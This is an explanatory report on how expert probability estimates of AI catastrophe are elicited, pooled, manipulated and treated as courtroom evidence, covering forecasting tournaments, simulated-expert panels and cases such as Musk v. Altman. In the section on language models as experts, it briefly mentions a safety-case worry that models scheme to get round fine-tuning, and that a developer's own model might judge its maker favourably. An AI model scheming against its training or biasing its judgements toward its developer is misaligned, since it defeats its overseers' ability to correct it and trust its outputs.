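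Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* complained that few people understand both AI development and the fields in which AI might do harm, and that formally eliciting experts' estimates is expensive.

### Pooling the estimates

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of some disaster at 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five numbers divided by five. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product. The median is the middle estimate.

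| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Highest raised from 10% to 50% | 10.2% | 0.14% | 0.1% |
| Lowest cut from 0.001% to one in a billion | 2.2% | 0.016% | 0.1% |

If the legal limit were 1%, the developer would fail under the arithmetic mean but pass easily under the geometric mean or the median. One very high estimate can dominate an arithmetic mean, and one extremely low estimate can sharply lower a geometric mean. A single extreme estimate has little effect on the median, but the median would also stay at 0.1% even if the two most worried experts were certain of disaster.

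The right choice depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the probability of disaster is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are roughly estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. An adjudicator deciding whether the public should bear a risk usually has more reason to start from the arithmetic mean, because a one-in-five chance that the 10% estimate is right is by itself a 2% risk.

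A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts estimate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares ways of pooling forecasts from a 2022 tournament, leaves out the zeros, and so excludes the most sceptical participants. An organiser also cannot simply pick the rule with the best record. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues studied 516 pooling algorithms in a paper listed in RePEc's *Report NEP-FOR-2026-07-13* (2026), which, according to its title, challenges the idea that the success of such methods is predictable.

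The practical check is to set the rule for combining experts' estimates before collecting any, and to publish every individual estimate afterwards. Anyone can then recalculate the result under another rule. If the decision would change, the adjudicator knows that it depends on the rule as well as the experts' estimates.

### Choosing the experts and the question

A developer seeking permission wants a low number, and a claimant trying to stop the developer wants a high one. Either can start by choosing experts likely to give that number. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If each person gave their group's figure, a panel of eight concerned experts and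 two sceptics would have an arithmetic mean of 16%. With two concerned experts and eight sceptics, the mean would be 4%, and the median would fall from 20% to 0.12%.

Distortion can occur without bad faith. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for a conclusion they already want. They recommend explicitly assigning outsiders to find flaws, much as a court relies on opposing lawyers. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. In elicitation, the opposing side could choose a second panel to answer the same questions. The organiser should also disclose which experts declined to take part or dropped out.

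The wording of a question can affect experts' numbers as much as the choice of panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. The survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match.

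The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that these questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expert's best answer to the survey question is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The institute corrected its report, but nobody can tell which question the respondents thought they were answering. If researchers with no stake in the answer can make this mistake, an interested party could easily exploit it. An organiser can guard against this by preregistering the question, which means that before anybody answers, they publish its exact wording and the rule for deciding whether the event has happened.

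Preregistration does not stop a party from choosing a convenient event, and a lawyer could describe events with very different probabilities as "an AI disaster". In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

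People also anchor on numbers they have just seen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, participants first saw examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so either or both could have caused the drop. Experts who have thought about the question for years may be much less susceptible. An organiser can test for the effect by giving each format to half the panel, and should collect the first estimates before showing anybody a reference figure.

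### Splitting, merging and omitting branches

The amount of detail in an event tree influences the probabilities experts give when they fill it in. In *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), students judged the same event more likely when it was described in more detail. When asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, they answered 58% on average. When the researchers instead asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

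Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people begin by dividing the probability equally among the listed outcomes and then adjust too little. In five studies, people gave different answers when the possibilities were divided differently. Knowledge of the subject reduced the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

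Suppose an expert believes that a catastrophe has a 10% probability, but starts by giving every listed outcome an equal probability and adjusts only four-fifths of the way to that belief. If the outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the expert starts at 50% for catastrophe and ends at 18%. If the organiser splits catastrophe into three kinds, the expert starts at 75% and ends at a total of 23%. With one catastrophe outcome and three harmless ones, the expert starts at 25% and ends at 13%. A party that wants a low figure can therefore list all the dangerous outcomes as one and divide the safe outcome into several.

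The effect is too irregular to correct with a standard discount. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that the judged probabilities of the parts can add up to more or less than that of the whole. A sensitivity analysis is a better check. The organiser repeats the exercise with a differently divided tree and reports how much the answer changes. The organiser can also ask for the total directly and compare it with the sum of the branches.

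Leaving a branch out of a fault tree has a larger effect. In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of their 1978 study), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw seven branches, including "all other problems", and assigned 7.8% of failures to that last branch. Another group saw the tree without three of the specific branches, to which the first group had assigned a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have assigned about 47% to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure was about half of what it should have been.

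A safety case with a catch-all branch for "other routes to harm" can lead to the same mistake. Experts who are shown the developer's tree are likely to assign that branch too low a probability, even if they could have named the missing routes themselves. The opposing panel should therefore write its own list of routes to harm before seeing the developer's tree.

A party can also report only the panel or round it likes. If five independent panels each have an even chance of producing an estimate below the legal limit, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Within a single panel, estimates that differed a hundredfold in the first round may agree by the last, and the adjudicator cannot tell whether evidence or social pressure produced the change. Organisers should disclose every round of every panel, including panels they abandoned. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement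 in which independent experts audit a developer's risk model before a regulator compares the results with its limits. These auditors would be well placed to check for missing rounds.

### When scoring rules reward honesty

Scoring rules are used to pay or rank forecasters by comparing their probabilities with what happens. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a score (p − q)² higher than if they had stated q, so they do best by stating q. Statisticians call rules with this property proper.

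Paying experts for accurate forecasts motivates them only if someone will be able to observe the outcome and pay them. Nobody can collect on a forecast of human extinction, and a payment in 2100 means little to an expert today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

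The incentive also disappears if the expert has a larger stake elsewhere. Suppose a consultant who loses $1,000 for each point of Brier score believes a risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 100,000. The expected cost of the lie is about a tenth of a cent. The logarithmic score, another common rule, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but at the same $1,000 per point the expected cost is still only about $3.60. Both amounts are trivial compared with the consultant's next contract or a developer's revenue from an early release.

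Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It has matched ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other signs of skill that can be measured without outcomes, including how forecasters behave while they work. These methods may help find good forecasters, but reciprocal scoring gives a panel chosen by one party a reason to predict that party's usual view.

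### What tournaments and panels found about AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022, was an attempt to settle the disagreement about extinction. Hadshar reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range forecasts) went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

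In the study reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed their forecasts for four months, with payments for persuasive arguments, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

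The choice of participants may also have widened the gap. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

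The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 shorter-range questions to be resolved. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Weighting participants by their records, as Cooke's method does, would therefore probably have changed the pooled risk estimate very little. On the short-range questions, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than a typical individual's.

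Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise a risk estimate only if faster progress is more dangerous, as LEAP's experts think it is. In the 2026 survey, they estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years if it progresses rapidly. An adjudicator who wanted a single figure would also need the probability of each scenario. These estimates can't be compared with the XPT figures above to see whether opinion has shifted since 2022, because the XPT figures are for extinction.

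Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance to the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%. Both groups raised their expectations of AI's overall impact within nine months, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A panel's estimate can therefore go out of date between the writing of a safety case and a hearing. A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Murphy and colleagues found that each of these accounted for about half the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts.

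### Should such estimates inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk should have no role in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI has no suitable reference class, meaning a group of past cases from which to take a frequency. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, even the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

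Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record cannot validate someone's estimate of extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections may not transfer to extinction. Scoring rules are also bad at catching people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. They calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

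That number applies when the two forecasters answer different questions, because luck in the questions then outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. A test using only rare events would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events. If the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. A test can therefore detect exaggeration of rare risks, although it would have to use events other than extinction.

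Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to become AI researchers and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which makes it rational to report the high end of a range. This last point is weaker, because an honest average can also look like the high end. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, which is about 0.5%.

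The law professor Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long regulated risks they could not quantify, including pandemics and genetic modification. Where a technology carries a "nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm", Tokson would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson also argues that the estimates have some basis, because extinction by AI would require several steps, such as the development of superhuman systems and a failure to align them with human goals, and each has partial precedents. Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results.

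The reply rebuts the idea that governments must wait for precise numbers, but it does not make the numbers reliable. Deciding whether a risk is "nontrivial" still requires a rough probability judgement. The precedents are also loose. Tokson mentions species that invasive animals drove to extinction, and it is hard to see what frequency an analyst should take from them. Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts reportedly gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or something equally bad. This appears to be *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, where the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording.

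If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of the probability of extinction, a developer's figure of one in ten million is as unjustified as a critic's 12%, and the side that bears the burden of proof loses. Their argument is weaker against estimates for narrower questions. Past attacks help experts estimate how often ransomware gangs succeed against small businesses, but there is no comparable evidence for extinction.

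### Language models as experts

Human panels are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, so Barrett and colleagues proposed running Delphi with language models instead. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to simulate 50 experts with roles such as economist or futurist. Each gave a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and answered again. The process stopped when the answers were close enough, or after five rounds. The final average gave the most weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

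Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus that were newer than the model's training data. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, meaning that events it rated 70% likely, for instance, happened closer to 70% of the time. But its answers were less extreme, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who knew only that 40% of such questions resolve to "yes", and answered 40% every time, would be perfectly calibrated.

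Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber safety case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that commercial incentives discourage developers from shutting a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme to get round fine-tuning. Ten repetitions produced similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. Repeatability is useful to an adjudicator, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes. Giving more weight to steady answers can also favour answers that should have changed.

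*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated experts with human ones on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. But if five probabilities in a chain were each 6% too low, their product would be 27% too low, and the paper warns that the simulated panel may have underestimated the total risk. The simulated experts were also less consistent than the human ones. For some factors, their estimates implied that a model able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one able to do only an easier task.

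Simulated panels make some kinds of manipulation much easier. A developer could try hundreds of combinations of roles, prompts and settings in an afternoon and report the most favourable result. The developer should therefore register the model and the full instructions in advance and disclose every run. If it used its own model, an opponent could reasonably ask whether training had affected the model's judgement of its maker. A regulator could also rerun the exercise with its own questions and another company's model, which it could rarely afford to do with human experts.

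## Whether a court will hear the number

A probability from an expert panel or a safety case can influence a verdict only if the court lets the jury hear it. American law has especially detailed rules about what jurors may hear, partly because they do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can check how they used a misleading number. A federal judge can exclude a risk estimate because its method is unreliable, because it merely repeats what somebody said outside court (hearsay), or because it would prejudice the jury more than it would help. In March 2026, the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI excluded estimates of the risk of human extinction because they were hearsay and more prejudicial than helpful.

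### What an expert has to show

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 (2023), whoever calls an expert must convince the judge that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 reflects *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects. The Court required trial judges to screen out unreliable experts and suggested five things to consider: whether anyone can test the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. According to the official notes in the US Code, no single factor is decisive. A judge can also exclude an opinion if there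 is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Some state courts, including New York's, ask mainly about general acceptance.

Since December 2023, the text of Rule 702 has stated that the judge must find these requirements met "more likely than not". This was already the law, but *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight for the jury. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) recounts the six years of committee work behind the change.

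The standard applies to the reliability of the expert's method. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% does not have to show that 2% is probably correct. If two experts use different reliable methods and get 2% and 0.01%, the judge can admit both estimates and let the jury choose.

Estimates of catastrophic risk do badly on some of the *Daubert* factors and better on others. Suppose an expert wants to give a jury the LEAP panel's 5% estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Nobody can test the figure before the trial, and it has no known error rate. A good record on shorter-term questions would not help much either, as the 2022 tournament showed. Specialists also disagree about whether to rely on such figures. On the other hand, the researchers have published their surveys. An organiser who preregistered the question, collected the first estimates in private and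 disclosed every answer could also point to real standards and controls. A failure rate measured over thousands of representative trials would satisfy the factors much more easily.

The expert then has to deal with hearsay, which the US Code's *Rule 801* (2010) defines as a statement made outside the current hearing and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent speaker. A survey of 100 absent experts is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove how large a risk is. Under Rule 703, expert witnesses may base an opinion on hearsay if specialists in their field would reasonably rely on it, but they usually may not reveal the hearsay to the jury unless its value for judging the opinion far outweighs its prejudicial effect. They must also contribute some analysis of their own.

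Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant and reliable evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial when it encourages jurors to decide for a bad reason, such as fear. For example, a juror who hears that AI may kill everyone might want to punish an AI company even if the case is about a broken contract.

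### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and put $38 million into it. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. His AI safety expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

Russell offered four opinions:

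- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people at almost everything) despite the risks.
- The risks could become catastrophic if nobody adequately addresses them.

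OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all four. At a hearing on 13 March 2026, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humanity's existence at 1% to 3% a year over ten years. That would compound to about 10% to 26% over the decade. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that a risk existed.

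In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, issued on 25 March 2026, Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found Russell qualified and allowed everything except the opinion about catastrophe. OpenAI had objected that Russell did not examine its safety practices, but she held that testimony about AI's power and risks could still help the jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI had also dismissed the opinion about incentives as "nothing more than Russell's say-so", but she pointed to Russell's long experience and the evidence of massive private investment in AI.

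The judge excluded Russell's opinion about catastrophe for two reasons. First, an expert may not serve as a "conduit" for other people's hearsay, and Musk's side had confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own. Second, she held under Rule 403 that, to the extent the opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities", the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as proof.

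Russell's summary of the opinion contained no number, so the lawyers disagreed about what Judge Gonzalez Rogers had banned. On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo defended a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo argued that the order covered only numerical estimates. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and barred Russell from discussing catastrophe or extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said. When Molo insisted that the risk was real, she called it ironic that Musk was developing the same technology.

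Russell testified on 4 May. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that he warned of a "winner-take-all" struggle over AI, and that Musk had raised the prospect of superhuman AI one day killing everyone. The jury therefore heard about extinction from Musk, a party to the case, but could not hear an expert assess the risk.

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not depend on any of this. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. Even if an appeals court thought the judge should have let Russell say more, it would be unlikely to overturn a decision about a filing deadline for that reason.

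### What the ruling leaves open

Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether an expert may give their own extinction probability. Such an expert would avoid the objection that they were merely passing on hearsay, so the main obstacle would be Rule 702. The expert would have to explain how they reached the number, perhaps by setting out an event tree, giving the evidence for each branch and showing how the total changes under other assumptions.

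Her treatment of another expert in the same order suggests that an expert's method need not be standard. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft objected that Wazzan had used no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. Gonzalez Rogers admitted the estimate anyway. Wazzan had explained how it followed from four factors: Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders proposed for him in 2017, his stake in his later company xAI, and his non-financial contributions. She held that the objection to his choice of factors affected the testimony's weight, not its admissibility.

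The comparison offers a risk expert only limited encouragement. Wazzan's factors came mostly from documents and financial history that the other side could check. The jury would also have needed some figure to calculate an award that might have reached $134 billion, but nobody needed an extinction probability to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Where the size of the risk is in dispute, as in the November 2026 suit that seeks to stop AI development, an extinction probability would be far more relevant, and Rule 403 would be a weaker reason to exclude it.

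A party can also let excluded evidence back in. Gonzalez Rogers allowed either side to ask her to reconsider a ruling if the other "opens the door". For example, if an OpenAI witness had assured the jury that the risk of catastrophe was negligible, Musk's lawyers could have asked to respond with evidence that it was not. A developer that wants to keep its critics' numbers out of court should therefore be careful about introducing reassuring numbers of its own.

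This ruling comes from a federal trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. It is still likely to be useful to lawyers who want to exclude a borrowed probability.

### The one-in-12-million couple

In *People v. Collins*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1968, the probability came from a prosecutor. Witnesses to a robbery had described a white woman with a blonde ponytail and a Black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events is the product of their separate probabilities, and then suggested these figures:

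| Characteristic | Suggested frequency |
|---|---|
| Yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplied together, they give 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the state's highest court overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction.

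The prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six figures. The characteristics were also not independent, because many men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them did, the moustache would add no information, and the result would be 1 in 3 million. The row for an interracial couple also partly repeats the rows describing the man and the woman. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can produce the same error if their failures are not independent.

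Even a correct figure of 1 in 12 million would not have been the probability that the Collinses were innocent, a confusion known as the prosecutor's fallacy. In an appendix, the court calculated how likely it was that another couple also fitted the description. Suppose that 12 million couples could have been in the area. On average, one would match. The probability that none matches is about 37%, that exactly one does is also about 37%, and that two or more do is about 26%. The robbery showed that at least one such couple existed, so the probability that there was another is

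0.26 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.42.

On the prosecutor's own figures, then, there was a chance of more than 40% that at least one other couple fitted the description.

The court warned that mathematics "must not cast a spell" over jurors, but it did not object to mathematics in general. Its criticisms would apply to any risk estimate made by multiplying guesses, even if the witness explaining the multiplication is highly qualified.

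### Should jurors use Bayes' rule?

In *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence* (1970), Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed that an expert tell the jury how common a characteristic was, then use Bayes' rule to show how much the match should change the probability of guilt for a range of starting probabilities. Each juror could choose a starting probability based on their own view of the other evidence.

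In one example, the police find a palm print on a murder weapon that matches the defendant's, and only one person in 1,000 has such a print. A juror who had put the probability of guilt at 25% would now put it at 99.7%, and one who started at 1% would reach 91%. Showing jurors this calculation corrects the mistake in *Collins* because they can see that the frequency of the print is not the probability of innocence.

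The law professor Laurence Tribe objected in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), and one of his main concerns was that numbers crowd out whatever is hard to measure. In the calculation, only the killer or somebody with a similar print could have left the matching print. But the defendant might have handled the knife innocently, or somebody might have planted the print. If there were a 5% chance of finding the defendant's print for one of those reasons even if he was innocent, the juror who started at 25% should reach only about 87%, rather than 99.7%. There are no statistics from which to estimate that chance.

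Tribe also thought that asking jurors for a starting probability of guilt was inconsistent with the presumption of innocence. Jurors might count the same evidence twice, first in the starting probability and again in the formula. A jury that convicted at a stated 95% would be openly accepting a 5% chance of punishing an innocent person. And if ordinary people could not follow the reasoning, trials would lose some of their value as a public judgement on the accused.

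Finkelstein and Fairley published a reply in the same journal, and other scholars have continued the argument. The strongest argument for using Bayes' rule is that jurors who hear a frequency must combine it with the other evidence somehow, and they may make worse errors if they do it by intuition. Convicting without stating a probability also does not make wrongful convictions rarer. The formula can include the possibility of a planted print, as the calculation above does.

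Some of Tribe's objections matter less for AI risk. For example, a developer applying for a licence has no presumption of innocence. His objection that numbers crowd out factors that are hard to quantify is more serious, because it is as easy to leave out the chance that a safety argument is wrong as the chance that a print was planted.

English courts tested Bayes' rule in practice in *R v Adams*. DNA from a rape matched Denis Adams, and the prosecution said that only 1 in 200 million men would match. All the other evidence favoured Adams. The victim described a man in his twenties, while Adams was 37, and she did not pick him out. His girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence argued that the figure was perhaps 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. It called the Oxford statistician Peter Donnelly to teach the jury how to combine the DNA with the other evidence.

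An example shows why the defence wanted the jury to use the formula. Suppose a juror starts with 200,000 men who could have committed the crime, and thinks the victim's evidence is nine times as likely if Adams is innocent and the alibi twice as likely. The odds of guilt before the DNA evidence are then about 1 to 3.6 million. The prosecution's figure raises the probability of guilt to 98%. A match probability of 1 in 20 million raises it to 85%, and 1 in 2 million to only 36%. Without the formula, the juror might find all three figures overwhelming.

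Adams was convicted, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they did not want to use Bayes' rule. At the retrial, experts from both sides helped prepare a questionnaire that jurors could use to calculate the odds. Jurors could write in, for example, how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. They convicted Adams again. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but strongly criticised the use of Bayes' rule in jury trials.

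The judges found nothing wrong with the mathematics in either appeal. They doubted that jurors should reason this way. That concern carries less weight when the decision-maker is a judge or regulator who has time to check the calculation and must give written reasons.

### When the number comes from the company

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer says in an interview that there is a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe. An expert who repeated the figure in court might face the same objection as Russell. But someone suing the developer could offer the interview itself as evidence, because a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side uses it against that party.

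The rule also covers employees. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, part of a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a truck driver who crashes into a car and says, "I should not have been drinking". Courts often used to refuse to admit such a remark against the trucking company unless the company had authorised the driver to speak for it. The present rule covers the remark if it concerns the employee's work and the employee makes it while still employed. A safety researcher's internal estimate of a model's risk would normally qualify, but a receptionist's remark about the same model would not.

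Leaving the company therefore affects whether a court will admit a person's statements. In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about his reasons for leaving. The posts were hearsay, and she found the other purpose Musk offered for them irrelevant.

A party's statement also avoids some of the tests that an expert must pass. According to *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, the statement needs no guarantee of trustworthiness, and the usual limits on opinions and the requirement of firsthand knowledge do not apply. The theory is that a party can hardly complain that it cannot cross-examine itself, and it can always explain what it meant. The jury could therefore hear the chief executive's 10% even if he used no method to reach it, although a judge could still exclude it as irrelevant or unfairly prejudicial.

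A chief executive's statement that the risk is one in ten would be better evidence of what the company believed than of how large the risk was. If the company knew of a serious danger and took few precautions, the statement could help show that it was careless or reckless. It could also undermine a safety case that put the risk at one in ten million, since the company would have to explain why its chief executive thought the risk was a million times higher. A court should first check that the two figures conflict, because they might refer to different things, such as one model in one year and the whole industry over a century.

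An executive's statement that the risk is 10% is weak evidence of the actual risk. It reflects one person's belief, and an executive may have reasons to exaggerate, such as making the technology sound powerful or persuading the government to regulate competitors. One company's statement is also not automatically admissible against another company.

Under this exception, a critic can use the risk estimate in a developer's safety case against the developer, but the developer cannot use it to prove that its product is safe. To do that, the developer would usually have to call a witness who can defend the estimate under cross-examination. Developers may respond by recording fewer estimates. A regulator could prevent this by requiring them to record their estimates, which would also give future claimants better evidence.

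### Numbers produced by AI

A developer might ask a language model for a risk estimate, as Barrett and colleagues did with their panel of simulated experts. If a human expert relies on the model's answer, Rule 702 applies. It is less clear that the rule applies if a technician with no knowledge of the model's reliability prints the answer and brings it to court. Furman adds that the hearsay rule probably would not help, because its purpose is to allow cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a computer program.

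The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft it published in August 2025, machine-generated evidence presented without an expert would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The US Justice Department said the rule would serve "little purpose" because existing rules were enough, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

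In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

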